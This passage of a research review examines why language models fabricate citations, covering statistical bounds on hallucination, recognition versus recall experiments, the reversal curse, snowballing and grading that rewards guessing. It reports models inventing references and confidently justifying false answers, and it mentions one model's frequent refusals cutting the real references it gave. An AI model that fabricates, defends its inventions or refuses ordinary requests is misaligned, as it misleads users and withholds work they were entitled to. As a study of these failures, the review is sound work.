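The evidence on citations supports their caution. In Niimi's test, GPT-4.1 made more mistakes on papers with fewer than about 1,250 citations, and a paper with several hundred citations has surely appeared more than once. For his group of obscure real works, Naboulsi chose ones cited between 2 and 49 times because he judged that models were unlikely to have memorised them. Most of those should also appear more than once in a large crawl of the web.

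The bound may matter more for narrow topics and for details. Kalai and Vempala extend it to separate types of fact, each with its own value of M. If half of all mentions of papers in a specialism were of papers mentioned only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of its references in that specialism, however few it invented elsewhere. A paper's title may also appear on dozens of pages while its full author list appears on one or two. Developers also remove duplicate documents from training text, which could leave only one copy of a record that many sites had repeated.

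### Whether the argument explains the asymmetry

The bound implies that a model that judges badly will also generate badly. A model that invents citations it can recognise as false judges well but still generates badly, which is consistent with the bound but doesn't follow from it.

One step in the proof nevertheless limits how often a model could catch itself. The following deduction is not one that Kalai and colleagues draw. Let B be the set of strings that the rule rejects, those with a probability of 1/|E| or less. The fabrications that the model writes and the rule then catches are the strings in both B and E. Their share of all output is limited as follows:

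p̂(B ∩ E) ≤ p̂(B) ≤ p(B) + δ ≤ 2·err_iiv + δ

The errors in B are part of B, so their total probability can't exceed p̂(B). By the definition of δ, p̂(B) is at most δ above p(B), the share of real text that the rule rejects. Real text makes up half of the Is-It-Valid test, so p(B) is at most twice err_iiv.

If err_iiv is 0.01 and δ is 0.02, caught fabrications can make up at most 4% of the output. In tests by Agrawal and colleagues, GPT-4 fabricated 46.8% of its titles. If a rule of this kind had judged them with those error levels, at least 42.8% of all the titles would have been fabrications that it passed as real. A model that often fabricates and usually catches itself, while rejecting few real titles, must therefore either be miscalibrated in the sense of δ or verify by something other than its own string probability.

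The condition about real text matters because the model in the birthday example, which has a δ of zero, rejects every wrong date it writes but also rejects the true birthdays of the same 20% of people. Its low probabilities show that it is guessing, not that a particular date is wrong. If researchers tested it only on its own answers, it would look like an excellent judge, because nearly everything it rejected would be false. They would find the weakness only by testing it on true birthdays it hadn't learned.

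Agrawal and colleagues tested each model only on titles it had produced, and nobody tested GPT-4 on references from real text, so some of GPT-4's success could be of this kind. Suppose GPT-4 caught 80% of its fabrications, which would be 37% of its output. A rule based on string probability, with a δ of 0.02, could catch as many only by rejecting at least 35% of the references in real text, weighted by how often they occur.

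Some models do reject real papers at that rate. DeepSeek-R1, which fabricated about a third of its references in the 26-model test, rejected 62.3% of the real entries in Kim and colleagues' benchmark. With so many false rejections, it could catch all its fabrications without being miscalibrated. The comparison is loose because the two tests covered different fields and DeepSeek-R1 gave its verdicts in words.

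GPT-4 probably didn't rely on the probability of the title either. A direct question makes the model compute the probability of "yes" after reading the title, not the probability of the title itself. A long or oddly worded title can be familiar even if it is improbable as a string. The indirect query asked for authors, which brings in further information. GPT-4 had also gone through post-training, so δ may have been large. The statistical argument is therefore compatible with Agrawal and colleagues' findings, but it doesn't explain how GPT-4 could tell real titles from invented ones.

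### Errors that a model makes itself

The Is-It-Valid test draws its false strings uniformly from E, whereas a model's own errors are the ones it gives the most probability. Suppose a field has a million plausible false titles. A hundred real titles each account for 0.4% of all mentions, but the model confuses each with one false variant and gives both versions 0.2%. Its probabilities are correct for the other 60% of mentions. The titles it gives 0.2% each account for 0.2% of mentions on average, so the model is calibrated even by the stricter standard. Yet 20% of its output is false, and the rule accepts every one of these false titles because 0.2% is far above one in a million.

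The same model would score nearly perfectly on the Is-It-Valid test, because it would accept only 100 of the million false titles, an err_iiv of 0.00005. This objection does not invalidate the proof, since an easier test only lowers the minimum error rate. But a good score on the test is not evidence that a model can recognise its own inventions. GPT-4's near-copies of famous books may reflect the same kind of confusion.

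### Architecture and the model's picture of the world

The proof applies to any model that assigns probabilities to strings, whatever its architecture. Kalai and colleagues argue that it still bears on actual chatbots, because a poor architecture raises err_iiv, and so raises the minimum. Their example is a trigram model, an older type that predicts each word from the two before it. It can't determine whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", because that depends on a pronoun at the start of the sentence, more than two words back. If half of the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", the model must be wrong at least half the time.

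This reply shows that architecture matters but not how a particular architecture fails. For instance, the bound can't separate the effect of writing a citation one token at a time from any other cause of a high err_iiv.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) accepts that better calibration and permission to abstain can reduce hallucination, but argues that calibration alone doesn't correct errors from a wrong internal model of the world. For example, a model that has learned a false reference from published papers may assign it a high probability, so a rule to abstain at low probability wouldn't exclude it. The proof by Kalai and colleagues doesn't cover such errors because it assumes that the training text is true.

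### Abstention and limited memory

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the bound. If only 5% of the answers in the training text are "I don't know", that model has a δ of 0.95, which lowers the minimum error rate to zero. Pretraining wouldn't produce such a model, because it would predict text very poorly.

Kalai and colleagues therefore regard hallucination as inevitable only for base models. A program that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. They argue separately that models keep guessing after post-training because exam-style grading gives no credit for abstaining.

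Xu and colleagues argue for a stronger kind of inevitability, using the limits of computation to prove that any language model must err on infinitely many inputs. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) discusses this proof but agrees with Suzuki and colleagues, who show that the probability of such errors can still be as close to zero as one likes, given enough good data and suitable algorithms. On this view, hallucinations that persist in practice are due to the data or the algorithms.

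Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, give a reason abstention may be hard to learn even for facts in the training text. They consider a model that must give each plausible claim a confidence score but has too little memory to store all the facts exactly. The training data contain no errors, and any claim outside the known facts counts as false. Guo and Li prove that, when facts are sparse among plausible claims and the model is scored by the usual logarithmic loss, the best strategy is to give every fact high confidence rather than forget some facts or lower confidence across the board. Most false claims get zero confidence, but some get the same confidence as the facts. The researchers saw this tendency in small models trained on random strings, and in larger ones fine-tuned on made-up identifiers and on real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books.

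This account suits citations better than the one based on facts seen once, because it also applies to references a model has seen many times. But it doesn't explain as easily how models recognise their own inventions. If an invented reference has the same score as a real one, no threshold on that score can separate them. Guo and Li point out that any rule based on such a threshold, including the one in the Is-It-Valid test, must trade false acceptances against false rejections. Models that recognise such inventions must be using some other information.

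### When generating is easier than judging

Judging can also be harder than generating. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector that receives an endless stream of true statements and must eventually determine whether a model ever produces false ones. The paper proves that this is as hard as working out exactly which statements are true, which is impossible for most collections of possible worlds. The detector receives no statements labelled as false, so it can't reliably distinguish a false statement from a true one that hasn't appeared yet.

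Generation is easier in the same setting. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had proved that a suitable algorithm can eventually produce only new, true statements, whichever world on a countable list it is in. It can do so by keeping to a safe subset of the true statements, whereas the detector has to assess everything the model might say.

This doesn't contradict Kalai and colleagues. They consider average errors over a finite set, and their models have to match the whole distribution of the training text rather than only a safe part of it. The Is-It-Valid problem also includes examples labelled as false, and Karbasi and colleagues prove that such labels make detection possible for every countable collection.

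*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) considers models that must have breadth, meaning that they can produce every valid string they haven't yet seen. Such a model can't avoid errors by producing only a narrow set of valid strings. For most collections of languages, no model that writes one token at a time can achieve breadth without also producing invalid strings, even with unlimited training examples. Allowing a limited shortfall in breadth doesn't help, at least for models that eventually stop changing as they see more data. Labelled false examples again make it possible to achieve breadth without invalid strings, which Kalavasis and colleagues take as theoretical support for human feedback in post-training.

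Models face this trade-off when asked for references. A model could avoid most inventions by citing only the best-known papers in each field, but it would then be of little use to a specialist. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.8's frequent refusals in the 26-model test also reduced the number of real references it gave.

The theorem fits citations poorly because it concerns producing valid strings that were not in the training text. A model can safely compose new statements of systematic facts, such as inequalities, but a book title that nobody has written before is almost certainly false. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may be able to learn this distinction, and so when to reproduce what they have seen instead of composing something new.

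## The memory argument that recognising needs less than recalling

People often recognise things they can't recall. Someone who can't think of an actor's name may pick it out of a list at once. If language models work similarly, a model could retain enough from training to recognise a paper's title but not enough to write it.

### Recall and recognition in people

In a free-recall test, people study a list of words and later write down as many as they can, in any order. In cued recall, they are given hints, and they recall more words when the hints are strongly linked to the words, according to the textbook chapter *7.7 Memory Processes*. In a recognition test, they see a set of words and pick out the ones that were on the list. Asking a model for papers on a topic resembles cued recall with a weak hint, while asking whether a given paper exists resembles recognition.

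One traditional explanation for why recognition is easier than recall is that recall takes two steps, searching for possible words and checking each one, while recognition takes only the check. If so, anyone who can recall a word should also be able to recognise it. Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson found exceptions in 1973. People in their experiments learned each word beside a weakly related one. They later failed to recognise many of the words on their own, yet recalled them when shown the original partner. For example, someone who learned "cold" beside "ground" might fail to recognise "cold" but produce it when shown "ground".

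Tulving and Thomson concluded that a cue works only if it matches the way the person first took in the information, a principle they called encoding specificity. So a paper's full title, though detailed, may not be the best cue for a language model. If the paper appeared in the training data mostly as a surname and a year in running text, those might help the model recall more about it than the title would.

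The comparison with people only suggests why a gap might exist, but probabilities explain it more directly. Suppose a model gives 10,000 titles about the same probability for a topic, and a few exposures to a real paper then raise the probability of its title to 1%. The model would still write that title only once in a hundred attempts. But the title is now about a hundred times as probable as any of the others, so software that compared its probability with an invented title's would pick the real one every time. A yes-or-no verdict is harder because the model has no second title to compare and needs some standard for how probable a real title should be.

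### Invented facts and three phases of training

Davidson and colleagues tested the memory argument by controlling what models learned. They used language models to invent 150 facts, 25 in each of six areas such as medicine and politics. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and trained eight open-weight models on them. The models were a smaller and a larger version of each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

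After each pass through the sentences, the researchers asked the models open questions ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?") and asked them to judge proposed answers. The training text contained only statements, so the models couldn't have practised either task. To offset any tendency to agree, the researchers asked for each judgement twice, once with "is the answer correct?" and once with "is the answer incorrect?".

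In the first phase, every model learned to verify the facts before it could generate them. Guessing accounts for part of this early advantage, but at some points verification was well above chance while generation was still near zero. As training continued, generation usually caught up and the gap narrowed, sooner in the larger models. In the smallest Phi-4 model, the gap persisted throughout. The training loss, which developers normally watch, did not reflect these changes and could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed.

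In the second phase, Davidson and colleagues trained the same models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models soon lost most of their ability to produce the invented facts. Verification declined more slowly and then levelled off, ending higher in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the facts. The two declines aren't directly comparable, because a verification score can fall only about 50 points before it reaches chance, but verification stayed level even while the loss on the original sentences kept rising. If the same happens in pretraining, a model could lose the ability to cite a paper it read about early on and still recognise the title.

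In the third phase, the researchers replaced the answer in every sentence about a fact and resumed training. The models then gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked to judge answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. Accepting both isn't always a contradiction, since a disease can have two cures, and nothing in the new sentences indicated that the old answer was wrong. Corrections to the literature often don't mark the old version as wrong either, so a model that learned a false reference from a preprint and later saw the corrected version might go on accepting both.

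Because the researchers controlled what each model saw and when, these experiments are causal evidence that recognition can need less exposure than recall and can outlast it. The experiments cover fairly small models learning facts late in training from short, clear sentences. The false statements are also easier to spot than those a citation checker faces. In the paper's examples, the researchers tested whether a model would wrongly link Hoibalbali with a real disease such as malaria. They did not ask whether a different invented substance cures an invented disease, because they thought that question had no definite answer. A model could therefore do well by noticing that two strange names belong together.

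### Prices, scores and lottery numbers

Only the companies that build the largest models can control their training data in this way, so for the OpenAI and Google models, Davidson and colleagues relied on differences in press coverage between share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They sampled 100 prices, 50 scores and 40 draws for each year.

As coverage increased, the gap between recognising and recalling opened and then closed, and it closed earlier for the better-covered subjects. It was still open for the 2013 basketball games, where GPT-5.4 produced only half of the scores but judged most proposed scores correctly. For lottery numbers the gap never fully closed, and the Gemini models produced almost no numbers from before 2010.

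This evidence is correlational. The researchers didn't measure coverage, and the three subjects differ in other ways. Closing prices move gradually from day to day, so a model that remembers roughly where the index stood in a given month can narrow down the price on a particular day, whereas one lottery draw doesn't help predict the next. The coverage explanation is more convincing because the same pattern appeared when the researchers controlled exposure directly.

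The smaller Gemini models were worse mainly at rejecting false statements. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 83% of false statements and accepted 82% of true ones, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rejected 56% and accepted 78%. Davidson and colleagues attribute this uneven decline to distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. In the GPT-5.4 family, however, both abilities declined by similar amounts from the largest model to the middle one.

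### A bias toward saying yes

A model that recognises true statements should also reject false ones. On average, GPT-5.4 accepted 82% of the true statements in the three sets, but also 36% of the false ones. The next table gives both percentages for all six models at two reasoning settings, which control how much a model writes before it answers.

| Model | True accepted, low reasoning | True accepted, medium | False accepted, low reasoning | False accepted, medium |
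|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 90 | 36 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 91 | 46 | 57 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 49 | 69 | 71 | 83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82 | 86 | 17 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89 | 90 | 25 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 78 | 63 | 44 | 37 |

An unbiased judge would say yes to half of the statements, since half were true. At the low setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close to half, while the other five models said yes to more than half. More reasoning made all three OpenAI models say yes more often to both true and false statements. It removed Flash Lite's bias, but only because that model rejected more true statements, and its verdicts became less accurate overall.

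With more reasoning, the simple difference between generation and verification scores grew slightly for every model except Flash Lite, whose gap narrowed because it got worse at verification.

Results differed widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. On the 2013 basketball games, GPT-5.4 was better at rejecting false scores than at accepting true ones, the opposite of its overall tendency. On the lottery, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false numbers in 40.2% of cases. The bias may therefore be strongest where a model has learned least and has to rely on a default answer.

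Some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows how a model can reach a verdict by guessing about the person asking the question, without remembering anything. In one response about a 2002 lottery draw, it accepted the numbers because statements in prompts of this kind often match the records they come from. In another, it reasoned that such specific numbers were probably invented to test whether it would hallucinate.

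The wording of a question about a citation can bias a model's guess. Offering "hallucinated" as a label, as the benchmark by Kim and colleagues does, may make the model more likely to judge a citation false, while asking "does this paper exist?" may make it more likely to answer "yes". A single percentage of correct verdicts therefore partly measures this bias.

### Features that respond to familiar names

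If a model recognises some names and not others, researchers should be able to detect the difference in the numbers it computes while reading. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this difference in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at any moment. These components are called latents or features, and some correspond to ideas a person can name.

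The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. In the middle layers of the network, they found features that were active almost only on known entities and others that were active almost only on unknown ones. The same features distinguished known from unknown entities in all four types. The researchers also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the features for unknown entities were more active on these titles.

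A small change to a name can change which feature is active. In Ferrando and colleagues' examples for the smaller Gemma model, the known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

To test whether this correlation was causal, the researchers changed the activity of the features and recorded what the model did. They asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they increased the unknown-entity feature, the model declined almost every question. When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer represent the feature, it declined far less often. Increasing the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could lead the model to invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson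 Brown, whom it had otherwise declined to discuss. The researchers also boosted randomly chosen features as a comparison. The effects were weaker in the two larger models, and the boosts were large, about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, before post-training, yet they affected refusals in the chat model. Post-training therefore seems to have taught the model to use a familiarity signal it already had. The same signal also affects recall. When the model answers a question about a player, certain parts of the network carry stored facts from the player's name to the place where the answer will appear. Increasing the unknown-entity feature made those parts draw less on the name, even when the player was famous.

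When the researchers asked Gemma 2 directly whether it knew an entity, it leaned toward "yes" even for unknown ones, and the features shifted that answer only a little. The model evidently had information about which entities were known or unknown, but its yes-or-no answers barely reflected it. Asking a model whether a paper exists may therefore underestimate what the model could detect.

Other researchers have used models' internal activity to predict errors without changing that activity. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, examined models on 15 kinds of task and found that their internal states indicated whether a query had appeared in the training data. A classifier used those states to predict hallucination before the model answered, with an average accuracy of 84.32%. This evidence is correlational, because the classifier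 may be using a signal that plays no part in the model's own behaviour.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a related mechanism in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. By tracing how features influence one another on the way to an answer, the researchers found that the model declines to answer factual questions by default and that features for familiar entities suppress this default. They tested this by boosting and suppressing features, so the evidence is causal, but the tracing method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

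In one case that Lindsey and colleagues describe, the model attributed a paper to a well-known researcher who hadn't written it. In their account, the familiar name switched off the refusal even though the model had no suitable paper to offer, so it produced a plausible one.

The model correctly recognised the researcher, and that recognition led it to answer. The human comparison doesn't suggest that recognition can lead to invention in this way. A request for papers on a topic might go wrong similarly, because the topic is nearly always familiar even when particular papers on it are not. Lindsey and colleagues didn't test this, but it would explain why models so rarely decline such requests, and why they can do better when asked about a single invented title, which has no familiar entity behind it.

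### Answers that a model ranks first but never writes

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared generating and judging on the same candidate answers and scale, which avoids most of the trouble with guessing. They put about 1,700 questions to three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each question asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a song or album's record label, or a work's author. They sampled 1,000 answers per question and added the correct answer if it wasn't among them.

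The measure resembles AUC but is calculated separately for each question. It is the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer scores higher.

The researchers scored every candidate answer in several ways, including the probability that the model would write it and the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether it was correct. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates whether an answer is right from the model's internal activity as it processes the question and answer.

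One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B was most likely to write "BMW", and it never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Pairing each of the two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The right answer scored higher in three pairs when answers were scored by the probability of writing them, in five when scored by the probability of "True", and in all eight when scored by the probe.

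For all three models and all four kinds of question, the probability of "True" ranked the answers better than the probability of writing them. This is good evidence that models can verify factual answers better than they generate them. About a quarter of the combinations the researchers tested concerned authorship. The probe ranked answers better still, beating the best score based on the model's outputs by a relative average of 40%, with a range from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

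For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. Under stricter conditions, which also required the model's probability of writing the correct answer to be below 1%, the figure was 7.2%. A few of these rankings could be luck, particularly for questions with few different wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues also trained the probe on labelled answers to other questions, so its success shows that the information is present in the model's activity, but not that the model can use it.

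These cases help explain why models gain little from checking their own answers. The next table gives the average accuracy across the three models for different ways of choosing an answer.

| Way of choosing an answer | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Always take the most probable next token | 21.2 |
| Most probable of 1,000 sampled answers | 22.3 |
| Answer the probe scores highest among the samples | 23.7 |
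| Same, with the correct answer added if missing | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3 |

Using the probe to choose an answer raised accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points over the model's standard answer. Adding the missing correct answers to the list raised it by another 8.3 points, because the probe often recognised them. Some answers are recognisable even though a model almost never writes them, which may also explain why Song and colleagues found so little benefit from filtering, while Davidson and colleagues found a gap on answers supplied by somebody else.

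This suggests a partial answer to whether GPT-4 could have replaced its invented titles with real ones. A model may hold enough information to recognise some real papers that it would hardly ever write. Asking it repeatedly wouldn't produce those papers, but it might recognise them in a list of candidates from a library catalogue. The last row of the table shows that judging also has a limit. For many questions, the model wrote a correct answer at least once, but even the probe failed to choose it. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of those answers were lucky guesses.

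### From title to author and back

Recall in language models also depends on the direction of the question. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, described models that learn "A is B" but can't then complete "B is". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains how they tested this with fictitious celebrities. For some, every training sentence put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For others, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne". When a prompt reversed the training order, the correct completion was no more probable than random words.

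That is a problem for the simple version of the memory argument, in which training leaves a weak trace that is enough for recognition. In the untrained direction, training seems to have left no trace, at least in the probability of the answer. Using that probability to choose between the right name and a wrong one would have worked no better than guessing. The experiment provides causal evidence because the researchers controlled the order of the training sentences, but it measured the model's completions, not its judgments of a name and description shown together.

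Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even in models trained on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, under which a few items occur very often and most occur rarely, so many facts may appear in only one order. Their remedy is to train on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names left intact.

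How a model learns also matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that, in one reversal test, a GLM model answered correctly about 80% of the time, while a Llama model never did. It attributes the difference to their training objectives, and a modified training method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

Reference lists usually put a paper's authors before its title, while journal websites and library catalogues often start with the title. A widely cited paper will appear many times in both orders. An obscure paper may appear in a model's training data only in other papers' reference lists, which would teach the model to produce the title from the authors but not the authors from the title.

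Agrawal and colleagues asked the model who wrote a given title. This indirect query works only if the model has learned to go from title to author, so it could reject a real paper if the model had learned the link only in the other direction. This may have happened with the real title that GPT-4 produced but couldn't attribute consistently, although the model may never have learned who wrote it. Asking for a paper by a named researcher has the opposite weakness, since it works only if the model has learned to go from author to title.

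A checker could reduce this problem by showing the model the full reference twice, once with the authors first and once with the title first. If the model has learned the link between authors and title in either direction, one version should match it. Asking about the title alone doesn't require that link, but the answer then depends on how familiar the title seems.

### When familiarity misleads

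Familiarity is a useful explanation because it predicts a model's mistakes as well as its successes. A model that accepts titles that seem familiar will sometimes accept a near-copy of a famous title, as GPT-4 did with two invented textbooks. It will also reject real papers it hasn't seen, as most models did with recent papers in the benchmark by Kim and colleagues.

Familiarity depends on more than shared words, though. "20 Angry Men" shares two words with the film "12 Angry Men", yet the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 responded to it. Ferrando and colleagues chose that example to illustrate the feature, so it doesn't show how often the feature would miss a near-copy. In the citation benchmark, models detected many small alterations to real titles, but near-copies were still among the harder fakes to catch.

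Errors can also come from an accurate memory of something other than what the question asks about. The BMW B58 engine exists, and so do the songs that Davidson and colleagues used as false answers to questions about the American singles chart. GPT-5.4 was especially likely to accept a song that had held the same position in an earlier week. A reference that pairs a real title with another real paper's authors creates the same difficulty, because every part is familiar and only the combination is wrong. Models in the citation benchmark missed this kind of error most often. To reject such a reference, a model needs to recall which authors belong to which title, so recognition loses much of its advantage over recall.

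None of the training experiments used citations. Davidson and colleagues used invented facts, and Berglund and colleagues used invented celebrities. Davidson and colleagues suspect that their clear, repetitive sentences understate the effects they found, since ordinary text is messier. For citations, the sentences could also overstate them. The made-up drug name "Hoibalbali" appears nowhere else in the model's training data, so even a faint memory of it is distinctive. Real and invented paper titles both consist of words that appear in thousands of other titles. A model may therefore need considerably more exposure to recognise a paper than to recognise a made-up drug, and perhaps almost as much as it needs to cite the paper correctly.

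## How word order and pressure to answer produce inventions

Besides what it remembers, two things may lead a model to write a title that it might reject if somebody else suggested it. The model writes a reference from left to right and can't take a word back, so it has to continue from any early mistake. Developers also tend to grade models without giving credit for blank answers.

### Openings that no real paper fits

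GPT-4.1's invented paper on RFM analysis began like the real one, with "RFM and CLV: Using", but continued with "Customer Data". Probably no real title starts with those words. But a model's next-token probabilities always add up to 1, so it still has to assign probability to some continuation, and "for Improved Decision Making" is the kind of phrase that often follows. Ordinary sampling has no step that deletes "Customer Data" and tries again. The model could stop and write that it can't think of such a paper, but references in the training text hardly ever end that way.

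Small chances of error add up over an author list, and one error can make the next more likely. Suppose a model recalls each of a paper's four authors with probability 0.85, whatever it has written so far. It gets the whole list right with probability 0.85⁴, or 52%, and makes an average of 0.6 errors per list. Now suppose that a wrong name lowers the chance of getting the next name right to 0.5, because the model is continuing a list that belongs to no real paper. The chance of a perfect list is still 52%, since a perfect list contains no wrong name, but the average number of errors rises to 0.8. Continuing from a wrong name adds errors to lists that already have one, but it can't explain the first error.

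Kalai and colleagues also argue against blaming word-by-word writing. Any set of probabilities for whole references can be expressed as a series of next-token probabilities. A model with the right probabilities would give "Customer Data" a probability of zero after "RFM and CLV: Using", and writing from left to right would do no harm. They note that this argument ignores computation, which is a large omission. A model must work out which papers on the topic exist and who wrote them before it can choose even the first surname well.

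### The snowballing experiments of 2023

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues tested what happens when the first word of an answer is wrong. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, another whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third whether a list of 12 flights connected two cities. The researchers expected these questions to need more computation than a model can do before producing its first token, yet both models opened with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time.

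ChatGPT answered 60.1% of the questions wrongly and GPT-4 answered 83.4% wrongly. Both always went on to justify their wrong answers. GPT-4 claimed, for example, that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. The researchers then opened a new session and asked the same model about the false claim alone, for example, whether 13 divides 9677. Averaged over the three sets, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%. In the 2024 conference version, Zhang and colleagues report 94% for Llama 2 70B.

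The senator questions are the closest to citations because they depend on remembered facts. GPT-4 got 435 of the 500 wrong and recognised its false claim in 323 (74%) of those cases. It said that John P. Hale of New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, but when asked separately, it correctly named Bowdoin as his college.

The test included only false candidates, so a model that always answered "no" would have recognised every error. GPT-4 didn't always answer "no", since it confirmed that Hale had represented New Hampshire, but the experiment didn't measure how often models reject true statements. The correct answer was also the same for all 500 questions in a set, so a slight preference for the wrong word could produce a very high error rate. That may be why GPT-4 did worse than ChatGPT.

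Zhang and colleagues also tried delaying the answer by adding "Let's think step by step" to each question. GPT-4's error rate fell from 83.4% to 3.9% and ChatGPT's from 60.1% to 9.4%, and both models answered every senator question correctly. This is strong evidence that answering too early had caused most of the errors. However, GPT-4 still recognised the false claims in 55 of its 58 remaining wrong answers, so even with the delay it sometimes wrote claims it could recognise as false.

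Raising the temperature hardly changed the error rates. The conference version by Zhang and colleagues adds that snowballing persisted under beam search, in which software develops several partial answers at once and can abandon the less probable ones. Beam search should help if the only problem is that a model can't go back, but it helps less if the model gives a high probability to a wrong opening and its justification taken together.

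A numbered list of papers could commit a model much as an opening "yes" does. Once the model has written "1." and a surname, the text implies that a paper follows. Zhang and colleagues didn't study citations, but asking for the same references with the authors first and with the title first would test this directly.

### Snowballing in newer models

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) looked for snowballing in long factual answers from open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 family. He used Claude with web search to label each claim as supported or unsupported. An unsupported claim was more likely to follow another unsupported claim than a supported one. The ratio of these two likelihoods rose with model size, from 1.08 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 1.71 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

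Chakrabarti's figures don't support his broad conclusion that bigger models are less reliable. The 8-billion-parameter model was less likely to fabricate than the smallest model, whether the previous claim was supported or not. After a supported claim, the chance that the next one was unsupported fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the larger one. After an unsupported claim, it fell from about 80% to about 50% (the first two figures multiplied by each model's ratio of the two chances). The ratio grew only because the chance after a supported claim fell faster.

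His other main measure, the relative rise in errors from the start of an answer to the end, has a similar problem. In biographies, the smallest Qwen3 model began with an error rate of 97%, so it had almost no room to get worse. The largest model's error rate rose by 230%, from about 14% to roughly 45%, so it deteriorated more but was still far more accurate than the smallest.

Unsupported claims might also cluster because some parts of a topic are obscure. Chakrabarti partly controlled for this by looking only at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. He also intervened as the answers were being written, using a stronger model to score the possible next tokens alongside the model being tested. Where the two models' scores diverged sharply, the software made tokens with unusual levels of disagreement less probable while keeping the average disagreement the same. This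 reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. Applying it only between one unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the fabrications that would otherwise have followed.

The intervention shows that how an answer continues after a fabrication affects whether another follows. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of commitment, because the scores also reflect the stronger model's knowledge. Chakrabarti treats the result as an upper limit on what a practical method could achieve.

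He also measured semantic entropy, which is high when a model gives answers with different meanings to the same question and is often used as a warning of hallucination. In the Qwen3 models, it was 28% to 34% lower for fabrications that directly followed another fabrication than for the first in a run. A model that has already invented a paper may show less uncertainty about the details that follow. This could be one reason models do better when they judge a claim in a new session, although Chakrabarti didn't test this.

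*PHRBench* (2026) tests whether models can recover from false text supplied by someone else. The researchers wrote true and false background statements for 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. On average, 18 models scored 7.7 percentage points lower with false statements than with true ones. GPT-5.2's score fell the most, from 61.6% to 44.7%. It was relatively rare for models to correct the false statement and then reach the right answer.

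Larger models often lost more points, but some of them also started with higher accuracy. The four Qwen2.5 models, which range from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, each lost 15% or 16% of their original accuracy. Among the Qwen3 models, the proportion grew with size, from 5% to 19%. The researchers planted the falsehoods, so *PHRBench* shows how much a false context can mislead a model, not how strongly a model sticks to its own inventions. *The Hallucination Snowball* reports a related pattern in chains of AI agents, where false claims were easier to catch at the first hand-over than later.

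### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Commitment explains how a model continues a false reference, but not why it starts one. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the guessing to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, guessing scores an average of p points and abstaining scores none. A model that developers select or train for the highest score should therefore never abstain.

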